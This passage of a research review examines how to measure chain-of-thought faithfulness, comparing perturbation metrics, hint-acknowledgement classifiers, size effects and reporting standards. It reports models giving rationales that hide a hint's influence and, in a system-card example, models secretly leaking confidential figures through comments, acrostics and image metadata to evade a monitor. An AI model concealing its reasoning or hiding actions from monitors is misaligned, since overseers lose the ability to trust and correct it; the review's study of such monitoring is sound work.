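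However, the judge and the annotators read the same text and were given similar definitions of unfaithful reasoning, which included justifying a predetermined answer and taking steps that don't support the conclusion. Their agreement shows that a language model can apply those criteria roughly as people do. They would also agree if a convincing rationalisation fooled them both.

Other weaknesses affect every method in the comparison. The annotators could probably tell whether an answer was right, which may have influenced their judgement. The labels also changed between releases. The benchmark paper reports 389 unfaithful chains, of which 204 had wrong answers (52% instead of 69%) and 185 had right answers. In the later release, the number with right answers fell to 107. The benchmark's documentation had also swapped the codes for right and wrong answers, an error its maintainers fixed in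 July 2026. Angdembay and colleagues regard the different results for right and wrong answers as more secure than the 69%, but they couldn't repeat the analysis with the older labels.

### Giving a model a known reason

Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, avoided human judgement by setting the reason for the model's answer themselves. In one example, they made one version of a model treat Rihanna as a researcher and another treat her as a lawyer. When asked whether she is a singer, both should answer no, but for different reasons. The explanation "Rihanna is a researcher" is therefore faithful to the first version and unfaithful to the second.

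They call their framework Causal Diagnosticity. A metric scores both explanations on the same edited model, and its diagnosticity is the share of pairs in which it gives the faithful explanation the higher score. A tie counts as half, so a metric that can't distinguish the two explanations gets 0.5. In the main experiments, the researchers used Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B and made the edits by stating the false fact in the prompt. They supplied the explanations so that each would mention the edited fact.

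| Metric | Fact-checking | Analogies | Counting objects | Multi-step questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filler tokens | 0.83 / 0.89 | 0.56 / 0.81 | 0.63 / 0.84 | 0.68 / 0.59 |
| Early answering | 0.76 / 0.84 | 0.53 / 0.86 | 0.57 / 0.72 | 0.47 / 0.44 |
| Adding mistakes | 0.53 / 0.43 | 0.59 / 0.64 | 0.61 / 0.58 | 0.54 / 0.40 |
| Paraphrasing | 0.56 / 0.53 | 0.54 / 0.43 | 0.43 / 0.39 | 0.45 / 0.53 |

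The first figure in each cell is for Qwen and the second for Gemma. Filler tokens did best overall and paraphrasing worst.

These are continuous scores, based on how far the probability of the answer fell. Zaman and Srivastava also tried the original yes-or-no versions with Qwen. On fact-checking, the figure fell from 0.83 to 0.50 for filler tokens and from 0.76 to 0.50 for early answering, probably because of ties. If the answer stays the same when either explanation is damaged, a yes-or-no test gives both explanations the same score and can't show which is faithful. Continuous scores did better in most cases, but for paraphrasing the yes-or-no version did better on three of the four tasks.

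Each comparison in this design uses one model and one question, which controls for the model's capability and the question's difficulty. The design can therefore show whether a metric ranks two explanations correctly for a given model. Comparing models requires a score of 0.3 to mean the same thing in one model as in another, and this design can't test that.

### Why filler tokens won

The filler-token metric may succeed because of the model's confidence. It takes the probability of the answer after the intact explanation and subtracts the probability of the answer after a row of dots. If the dots are the same for both explanations and the model gives the same answer after each explanation, the probability being subtracted is also the same. The metric then gives the higher score to whichever explanation leaves the model more confident.

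In the original version, each character of an explanation becomes three dots, so the rows of dots differ slightly. Zaman and Srivastava also replaced every explanation with the same short row, and the results improved on three of the four tasks and stayed about the same on object counting. Since the prompt states that Rihanna is a researcher, an explanation that repeats this will probably make the model surer than one that calls her a lawyer. That difference is a useful sign of which explanation fits within one model, but models also differ in how sure they are for many other reasons.

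The results also changed a great deal with model size. The table gives the diagnosticity of filler tokens for three instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2.5.

| Task | 7 billion | 32 billion | 72 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fact-checking | 0.58 | 0.69 | 0.54 |
| Analogies | 0.93 | 0.36 | 0.22 |
| Counting objects | 0.66 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Multi-step questions | 0.64 | 0.50 | 0.68 |

On analogies, the filler-token metric usually ranks the explanations correctly in the smallest model and backwards in the largest. Zaman and Srivastava found no consistent trend with size for this or the other metrics they tested. A tester who used filler tokens to compare these three models could be measuring something different in each.

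Some of the instability may come from the edits. An edit counted as successful if the faithful explanation was less surprising to the model than the unfaithful one. This was nearly always the case for fact-checking. For the analogies, which required the model to treat false capital cities as correct, it was the case less than half the time in the main experiments, so many of the analogy labels may be wrong. But the edits became more reliable in larger models, so failed edits don't obviously explain the reversal.

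The filler tokens test also lost its lead when Qwen2.5-7B wrote the explanations itself. Its diagnosticity was then between 0.49 and 0.53 on all four tasks, and paraphrasing came first. Zaman and Srivastava found no statistically significant difference between the two kinds of explanation overall, and the model's own explanations often didn't reflect the edits to analogies and object counting. Even so, the ranking of metrics depends on explanations that the model didn't write. *CASE* (2026), a study of how to make CoTs more faithful, chose filler tokens and early answering as its main perturbation tests because of this ranking, which may be too weak to justify that choice.

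### Answers that give away their source

Suppose the Huhulian question had no answer options, and a note in the prompt gave the answer as 11.3%. No sensible calculation leads to that number, so a model that answered 11.3% almost certainly got it from the note. If its CoT presents the number as the result of a calculation and never mentions the note, we can tell that the CoT is unfaithful without guessing what happened inside the model.

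*Faithfulness Metrics Don't Measure Faithfulness* (Gur-Arieh, Marasović and Geva, 2026) introduces BonaFide, a benchmark built on this principle. Angdembay and colleagues cite the paper as reporting perturbation metrics that scored below chance. Step removal also scored below chance against the human labels.

*Verbalising Model's Computation for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Detection* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tests a new detector on 1,016 chains from BonaFide. In each case, a hint pointed to a wrong answer and the model gave that answer. A chain is labelled "faithful" if it acknowledges the hint, and "unfaithful" if it omits the hint or invents another source. Only one chain in eight was labelled faithful.

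With labels this uneven, a test that labelled every chain unfaithful would be right 87.5% of the time. Wang, He and colleagues therefore reported balanced accuracy, the average of a method's accuracy on faithful and unfaithful chains, on which such a test would get 50%. Early answering got 54% with one model and 52% with another. Its AUROC was 0.53 with both, so it ranked the chains barely better than chance. A bias towards one verdict can't explain this, because AUROC doesn't depend on the threshold the tester chooses.

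A more basic reason to expect this result is that early answering measures whether the answer needed the text, while the benchmark's label records whether the text mentions relying on the hint. A model might write, "The note gives 11.3%, so I'll go with that." It had probably settled on the answer before writing anything, so early answering would count the chain as unfaithful, but the benchmark counts it as faithful because it names the real source. A metric could therefore measure perfectly whether the answer needed the text and still fail to predict the label.

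The models tested in this experiment also hadn't written the chains. Wang, He and colleagues fed chains by ten other models to Llama 3.1 8B and a 4-billion-parameter version of Qwen3, and measured how those two responded. An answer that is likely for one model before any reasoning may be unlikely for another, so the scores don't directly measure how much the answer of the model that wrote the chain depended on it.

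This may help explain why early answering did better on some of the *FaithCoT-Bench* chains in the same study. With Qwen3, its AUROC was 0.72 on the logic questions and 0.77 on the common misconceptions, but only 0.55 on biomedicine. A model that reads another model's chain is in much the same position as a human annotator. If the answer can't be predicted until late in the chain, both may treat the steps as contributing to it. The score would then agree with the annotators without showing how the original model reached its answer.

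### Would a corrected metric do better?

No one appears to have tested a noise-corrected or capability-matched metric against any of these three kinds of evidence. *FaithCoT-Bench* and Causal Diagnosticity evaluated the perturbation tests without subtracting the effect of a control edit, and neither grouped questions by margin. The poor results above therefore apply only to the uncorrected tests. No direct evidence shows whether the corrections make the scores better measures of faithfulness.

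The audit is the closest to a matched comparison because it splits the chains by correctness, which removes one difference in performance. Adjusting the step-removal score for chain length barely changed the inversion on correct answers. With the score's direction reversed, the AUROC went from 0.667 to 0.643. But correct answers can still have very different margins, which the audit didn't adjust for.

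Its data would suit a direct test. For each chain, a tester could delete a step, separately paraphrase the same step, and measure both effects in log-odds on the model that wrote the chain. The tester could then subtract the paraphrase effect from the deletion effect and check whether this corrected score predicts the labels better than the original score. Repeating the test on revealing tasks would show whether any improvement depends on the annotators' idea of faithful reasoning.

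To compare models, the tester would also have to show that chains with the same corrected score are about equally likely to be faithful whichever model wrote them. A good AUROC within each model isn't enough, because raising all of one model's scores by the same amount would make that model look more faithful without changing its AUROC.

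## How should results for models of different strength be reported?

Suppose two models each change their answers on 10% of the questions that are easy for them and 50% of those that are hard. If 80% of a test's questions are easy for the stronger model and 20% are easy for the weaker one, their flip rates over the whole test are 18% and 42%. Giving easy and hard questions equal weight makes both rates 30%.

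Both pairs of figures are correct, but they measure different things. To see why, suppose that everything that is easy for the weaker model is also easy for the stronger one.

| Questions | Share of the test | Flip rate, stronger model | Flip rate, weaker model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy for both models | 20% | 10% | 10% |
| Easy only for the stronger model | 60% | 10% | 50% |
| Hard for both models | 20% | 50% | 50% |
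| All | 100% | 18% | 42% |

The whole 24-point gap comes from questions that are easy only for the stronger model. "Holding difficulty fixed" can therefore mean comparing the models on the same questions, where they differ by 24 points, or on questions that are equally hard for each model, where they don't differ.

An auditor of one deployed system needs its flip rate on the questions its users ask. If the model finds nine in ten of those questions easy, the rate is 14%, and the 30% figure from an even mix of easy and hard questions would overstate it. Someone choosing between two models should test both on the questions their users will ask. A researcher studying scale should first compare models that differ only in size on the same questions. Comparing them again on questions that each model finds equally hard then shows how much of the effect of size comes from the larger model finding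 more questions easy.

### When adjusting for capability removes the effect

Capability can change a score without changing how much the answer depends on the reasoning. A weak model may guess, lose track of a calculation after the edit, or produce an answer that the software can't read, and a tester should adjust for these problems. But a stronger model may also need its reasoning less. If a researcher wants to know how size affects dependence, adjusting for capability would remove part of the effect being studied. To tell the two cases apart, the tester can ask whether the difference in scores would remain if the test measured dependence perfectly.

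In Xin's summary of the box-swap results, scale predicts capability on a task, and capability predicts reliance on the written steps. The 1.7-billion-parameter Qwen3 model followed the edit 38% of the time before post-training and 85% afterwards. Xin nevertheless concluded that post-training does not change reliance, because the two versions also differed greatly in how well they tracked the boxes, and versions of similar ability scored alike. That conclusion is reasonable if the question is whether post-training matters apart from capability. The 47-point rise is more relevant to a developer deciding whether to post-train this model, though better tracking of the boxes after the edit inflates it.

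OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) contains a similar choice. It compares Astra with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, on monitorability, which is how well a second model (the monitor) can infer facts about a model's behaviour from its CoT. At medium reasoning effort, Astra scored lower on almost every task, and its CoTs were much shorter than Sol's and more often empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared the models at longer, matched CoT lengths, the gap largely closed on three tasks but remained on two. On one of those two, a planted opinion from a patient shifted Astra's answers while the CoT gave what looked like an independent reason.

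The unmatched comparison is the right one for a customer who runs Astra at medium effort, because that customer gets the short CoTs. The matched comparison shows whether Astra's CoTs reveal less than Sol's at the same length. Matching also requires care with exclusions, because an empty CoT reveals nothing, and leaving out empty CoTs removes part of the decline that a user would experience. On one of the tasks, Astra was no worse than Sol at short lengths once empty CoTs were excluded.

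### Three classifiers and three rankings

The choice of classifier can matter as much as the choice of questions. Young applied three classifiers to the 10,276 CoTs from *Lie to Me* in which a model had switched to the answer suggested by a text hint. Each classifier judged whether the CoT acknowledged the hint. The first looked for 38 keyword patterns, such as a reference to a professor's suggestion. The second used the same patterns, then passed any CoT without a match to three language models, which decided by majority vote. The third was Claude Sonnet 4, instructed to judge whether the hint served as a reason for the answer.

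Overall acknowledgement rates were 74.4% with keywords, 82.6% with keywords and the panel, and 69.7% with Claude. Some individual models changed much more.

| Model | Keywords (%) | Keywords and panel (%) | Claude Sonnet 4 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale | 94.4 | 97.6 | 89.9 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 78.4 | 94.7 | 84.9 |
| OLMo-3.1-32B | 66.5 | 71.9 | 81.0 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 97.5 | 98.9 | 68.3 |
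| OLMo-3-7B | 70.9 | 80.2 | 56.9 |
| Seed-1.6-Flash | 26.5 | 37.1 | 39.7 |

Qwen3.5-27B ranks first of the 12 models with the panel and seventh with Claude, while OLMo-3.1-32B ranks ninth with the panel and third with Claude. A developer could truthfully advertise either model as the more faithful one. The rank correlation between the two orderings is 0.67, with a 95% interval from 0.16 to 0.90, so it is uncertain how closely they agree.

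The classifiers' verdicts differed most on hints that cited a professor's opinion. In 883 of the 2,034 cases with such hints, the panel method counted an acknowledgement and Claude did not, while the reverse happened only twice. In a typical disagreement, the model mentions the professor's answer, analyses the problem and reports reaching the same answer independently. Young considers both verdicts defensible. Claude's stricter verdict seems more useful here, because every CoT in the set comes from a run where the model switched to the hinted answer. Unless that switch happened by chance, a claim of independent analysis misleads the reader.

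Similar overall rates don't guarantee agreement on individual cases. For hints about an automated grader, the panel method and Claude differed by 2.9 points overall but disagreed on 19% of the CoTs. Young's keyword figures are also inconsistent, averaging about 74% across models but about 82% across hint types. The other two classifiers' averages match in both breakdowns, so the ranking reversals still hold.

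Changing the classifier affects model rankings more than broad patterns. Across the 12 models, the rank correlation between acknowledgement and accuracy without hints is between 0.73 and 0.76 for all three classifiers. Young recommends publishing the exact method, including any prompt given to a judge, and applying at least two classifiers to the same data. Publishing each classifier's figure for each model would be best, since a range alone would hide reversals in the rankings.

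### Why studies of model size disagree

The two OLMo models in the table come closest to a size comparison within one family, although they are different versions. Acknowledgement rises from 57% in the smaller model to 81% in the larger with Claude as the judge, but falls from 80% to 72% with the panel. A study of these two models alone could therefore report either trend, depending on which judge it used.

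Another source of disagreement is whether a study counts false alarms. In an experiment reported by Hase and Potts (2026), in *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness*, a monitor read a model's answer and CoT for a question containing a cue, such as a user's opinion. It then predicted what the model would have answered without the cue. Their main score was

G-mean = √(recall × specificity)

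Recall is the share of cue-influenced answers that the monitor flags, and specificity is the share of uninfluenced answers that it doesn't flag. If a model attributed every answer to the cue, its recall could reach 100%, but its specificity and G-mean would be zero.

Before training to improve faithfulness, the 4- and 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 models both had a G-mean of 35%. A 30-billion-parameter model correctly reported a cue's influence more often than the largest model, but it also reported influence more often when there was none. A hint test that includes only influenced answers would have ranked it above the largest model. After training, the largest model reached 70% and the smallest 61%, so size affected how much the models gained.

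These and other results on size look contradictory until one compares what each study measured.

| Study | What it measured | Result in larger models | Feature that affects the result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lanham and colleagues | Whether removing the CoT changes the answer | Fewer changes above 13 billion parameters | Models could answer many questions without reasoning |
| Boppana and colleagues | How early a probe can predict the answer | Better early predictions | Most questions tested recall |
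| Xin | Whether the answer follows a false step | More edits followed | Most problems required written steps |
| Aravindan and Kejriwal | Accuracy after a false step | Smaller losses | Models could recalculate from the question |
| Basu and Chakraborty | Whether deleting a step changes the answer | No clear trend | Models differed in training and accuracy |
| Siegel and colleagues | Whether explanations identify influential words | Higher scores | Comparisons stayed within families |
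| *Lie to Me* | Whether the CoT acknowledges a hint | No clear trend | Comparisons crossed families |
| Hase and Potts | Whether a monitor can detect a cue's influence | Equal scores at 4 and 235 billion | A plausible explanation could omit the cue |

The first three results are consistent if a model's reliance on its reasoning depends on how much it needs that reasoning. Xin therefore recommends that any trend with model size be stated relative to how hard the task is for the model.

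Xin scores the same behaviour in the opposite way to Aravindan and Kejriwal, so a model that resists a false step scores lower on reliance but higher on robustness. Results also depend on the kind of edit. In the maths study, redundant steps lowered even the smallest models' accuracy by at most 6 points, leaving little room for improvement with size, whereas changes of unit still lowered medium-sized models' accuracy by more than 5 points. With 100 problems per edit, an accuracy of 92% has a 95% interval from about 85% to 96%, so the study can't reliably rank large models that differ by a few points.

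The conflict between the results of Siegel and colleagues and those of Hase and Potts is harder to explain, because both studies compared models within families and counted false alarms. The studies may disagree because they used different cues. An inserted word can belong in a sensible explanation of a commonsense question, but a model trained to sound competent is probably less likely to write that it deferred to the user. Hase and Potts also tested only three sizes of one model. Running both kinds of edit on the same family would test whether the cues explain the conflict.

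### A minimum report

No single score can serve the auditor, the buyer and the researcher. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* likewise recommends standards that explain what each metric measures and where it fails, rather than searching for one universal score. A report on perturbation tests needs at least the following.

| What to report | Why |
|---|---|
| Accuracy with and without a CoT | An answer may stay the same because the model didn't need its reasoning |
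| Noise floor and control-edit rate | Some answers would have changed anyway |
| Direction of each change | A change to an unrelated answer is weak evidence that the model used the edit |
| Silent and stated recovery | A reader can see a stated correction but not a silent one |
| Results by margin and by correctness | The mix of questions can create or hide a difference between models |
| Intervals clustered by question | Repeated runs of one question aren't independent |
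| Exclusions, with reasons | Weak models often lose more runs |
| A second metric of a different kind | Dependence and accurate description can diverge |

Clustering can change an interval a great deal. Suppose a tester samples 20 continuations for each of 200 questions and finds a flip rate of 30%. Treating all 4,000 runs as independent gives a 95% interval of about 1.4 points either side. If m continuations of the same question have a correlation of r, the data are worth only

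effective number of runs = total runs / (1 + (m − 1)r)

With r = 0.5, the 4,000 runs give as much information as 381 independent ones, and the interval widens to about ±4.6 points. A tester can draw whole questions at random with replacement, recompute the result each time, and measure how much it varies. Xin did this 1,000 times. Hase and Potts resampled both questions and training runs, which is necessary when the claim is about a training method.

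Excluding unreadable answers can make a weak model look more accurate. *Lie to Me* calculates accuracy only from readable answers, and each model had between 0 and 58 unreadable answers out of 498. If a model with 58 unreadable answers got 72% of the rest right, its accuracy on all 498 questions would be 64%, counting unreadable answers as wrong.

A model's overall acknowledgment rate in a hint test also depends on which types of hint influenced it, because the test scores each model only on the hints that changed its answer. Qwen3.5-27B acknowledged 24% of the professor hints and 96% of the grader hints that had influenced it, according to Claude. Its overall rate would be 60% with an even mix of the two, and 82% with four times as many grader hints as professor hints. Reporting a separate rate for each type of hint avoids this problem.

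### A sample report for two invented models

The figures below are invented. They describe a mistake test on 1,000 four-option questions, with an irrelevant error as the control edit.

| | Small model | Large model |
|---|---|---|
| Questions excluded for unreadable answers | 60 | 10 |
| Accuracy without a CoT | 45% | 82% |
| Accuracy with a CoT | 68% | 90% |
| Answer changed with no edit (noise floor) | 14% | 3% |
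| Answer changed after the control edit | 18% | 4% |
| Answer changed after the false step | 46% | 16% |
| Recovered from the false step, with a stated correction | 9% | 38% |
| Recovered from the false step, silently | 45% | 46% |
| Gave the implied answer after the false step | 31% | 13% |
| Gave the implied answer after the control edit | 5% | 1% |
| Acknowledged an influential hint, lenient classifier | 71% | 66% |
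| Acknowledged an influential hint, strict classifier | 52% | 60% |
| Blamed a hint that had no influence | 12% | 5% |

The next table shows the rate of implied answers after the false step minus the rate after the control edit, in percentage points. It includes clustered 95% intervals for the overall figure and the margin groups.

| Questions | Small model | Share of its questions | Large model | Share of its questions |
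|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 26 (23 to 29) | 100% | 12 (10 to 14) | 100% |
| No-CoT answer clearly matched the final one | 8 (4 to 12) | 20% | 6 (4 to 8) | 75% |
| Undecided without a CoT | 25 (20 to 30) | 40% | 24 (17 to 31) | 15% |
| Reasoning overturned the no-CoT answer | 36 (31 to 41) | 40% | 38 (29 to 47) | 10% |
| Final answer was right | 22 | 68% | 10 | 90% |
| Final answer was wrong | 35 | 32% | 29 | 10% |

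On questions where the small and large models started from similar positions, there is no clear difference in how much they depend on their reasoning. The raw flip rates, 46% for the small model and 16% for the large one, suggest that the small model depends on its reasoning almost three times as much. Allowing for the control edit reduces that ratio to about two. The large model scores lower overall because it already favoured its final answer on three quarters of the questions.

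A buyer whose workload resembles this test should use the overall figures, 26 and 12. A researcher asking whether size matters beyond the need for reasoning should use the margin groups, though the large model's last group contains only 99 questions. Neither can use these results to say which model acknowledges hints more often, because the ranking depends on the classifier.

### What current reports include

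OpenAI's card follows several of these practices. It gives separate results for each task, CoT length and type of evidence available to the monitor. It omits results based on fewer than three positive cases, and results for planted changes that detectably affected fewer than 10% of cases. It also filters the data to reduce the influence of cases dominated by noise. Its main score, g-mean², accounts for both missed cases and false alarms.

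The card also shows why someone should read the examples behind a score. On one task, Sol's lower score came from two missed cases. On another, both models secretly leaked confidential figures while writing a conference summary. Astra scored better when the monitor saw only its actions, because it usually hid the figures in conspicuous comments, while Sol used subtler methods such as acrostics and image metadata. Astra's higher monitorability score came from being worse at concealment, so capability was clearly a nuisance variable here.

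These evaluations measure what a monitor can infer. They don't edit the CoT to test whether the answer depends on it, so they can't replace a perturbation test.

Academic studies tend to cover different parts of the list. Xin reports accuracy without a CoT, the direction of changes, unreadable answers and clustered intervals, but did not analyse the control condition generated for every problem. Aravindan and Kejriwal compare each damaged solution with an intact one, which gives a baseline for completing the problem but doesn't show the effect of a harmless edit. Young applies different classifiers to the same CoTs and reports how often their verdicts agree, but has no human labels to show which classifier is right.

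### Cost and hidden reasoning

A bare mistake test needs one new continuation per question. With the full set of controls it needs eight, two each for the original step, the false step, a paraphrase and an irrelevant error. A tester with a limited number of runs should use more questions and fewer continuations per question. If the correlation between continuations is 0.5, the standard error of a 30% flip rate is about 2 points when 800 runs are spread over 400 questions, and about 5 points when they are spread over 40. Two continuations per question are enough to estimate the noise floor.

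Classification is cheap. Young paid $48.99 for Claude to label all 10,276 CoTs, about half a cent each. Xin ran each of 25 models 7,200 times on one graphics card. Testing the strongest models costs more because they are larger and often produce longer reasoning, but their developers already pay for extensive evaluations before release.

The more serious obstacle is that companies often withhold their models' CoTs or show only summaries, so outsiders can't edit them. The final reply is a poor substitute. *Lie to Me* searched for keywords and found references to the hint in about 87.5% of the models' thinking but only 28.6% of their replies. For GPT-OSS-120B, the figures were 93% and zero. The paper suggests that models suppress the acknowledgement. A simpler explanation for some of the gap is that the prompt asked the models to select one answer, which doesn't require giving reasons.

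Rankings can also change when the CoT is unavailable. In OpenAI's evaluations, Astra scored lower than Sol at most CoT lengths when the monitor had only the CoT, but higher when it had only actions and final outputs. An outside tester with access only to the outputs would have reached the opposite conclusion from OpenAI's.

Developers can run the edits internally and publish the results, or give outside auditors access to the CoTs. Without that access, outsiders can still measure the noise floor, test edits to the question and, where the interface allows it, estimate what a model can do without reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* (2026) attempts such an estimate. A time horizon is usually the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in half of its attempts. The first estimate for Astra without a CoT was 150 minutes, but the available tests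 included too few long tasks. Adding ten hypothetical benchmarks with tasks of 2 to 96 hours, and assuming that Astra would fail them all, reduced the estimate to about 19 minutes, with an interval from 8 minutes to an hour. For a faithfulness report, accuracy without a CoT on the test's own questions is more useful than a general estimate, because it doesn't require assumptions about tasks that nobody ran.
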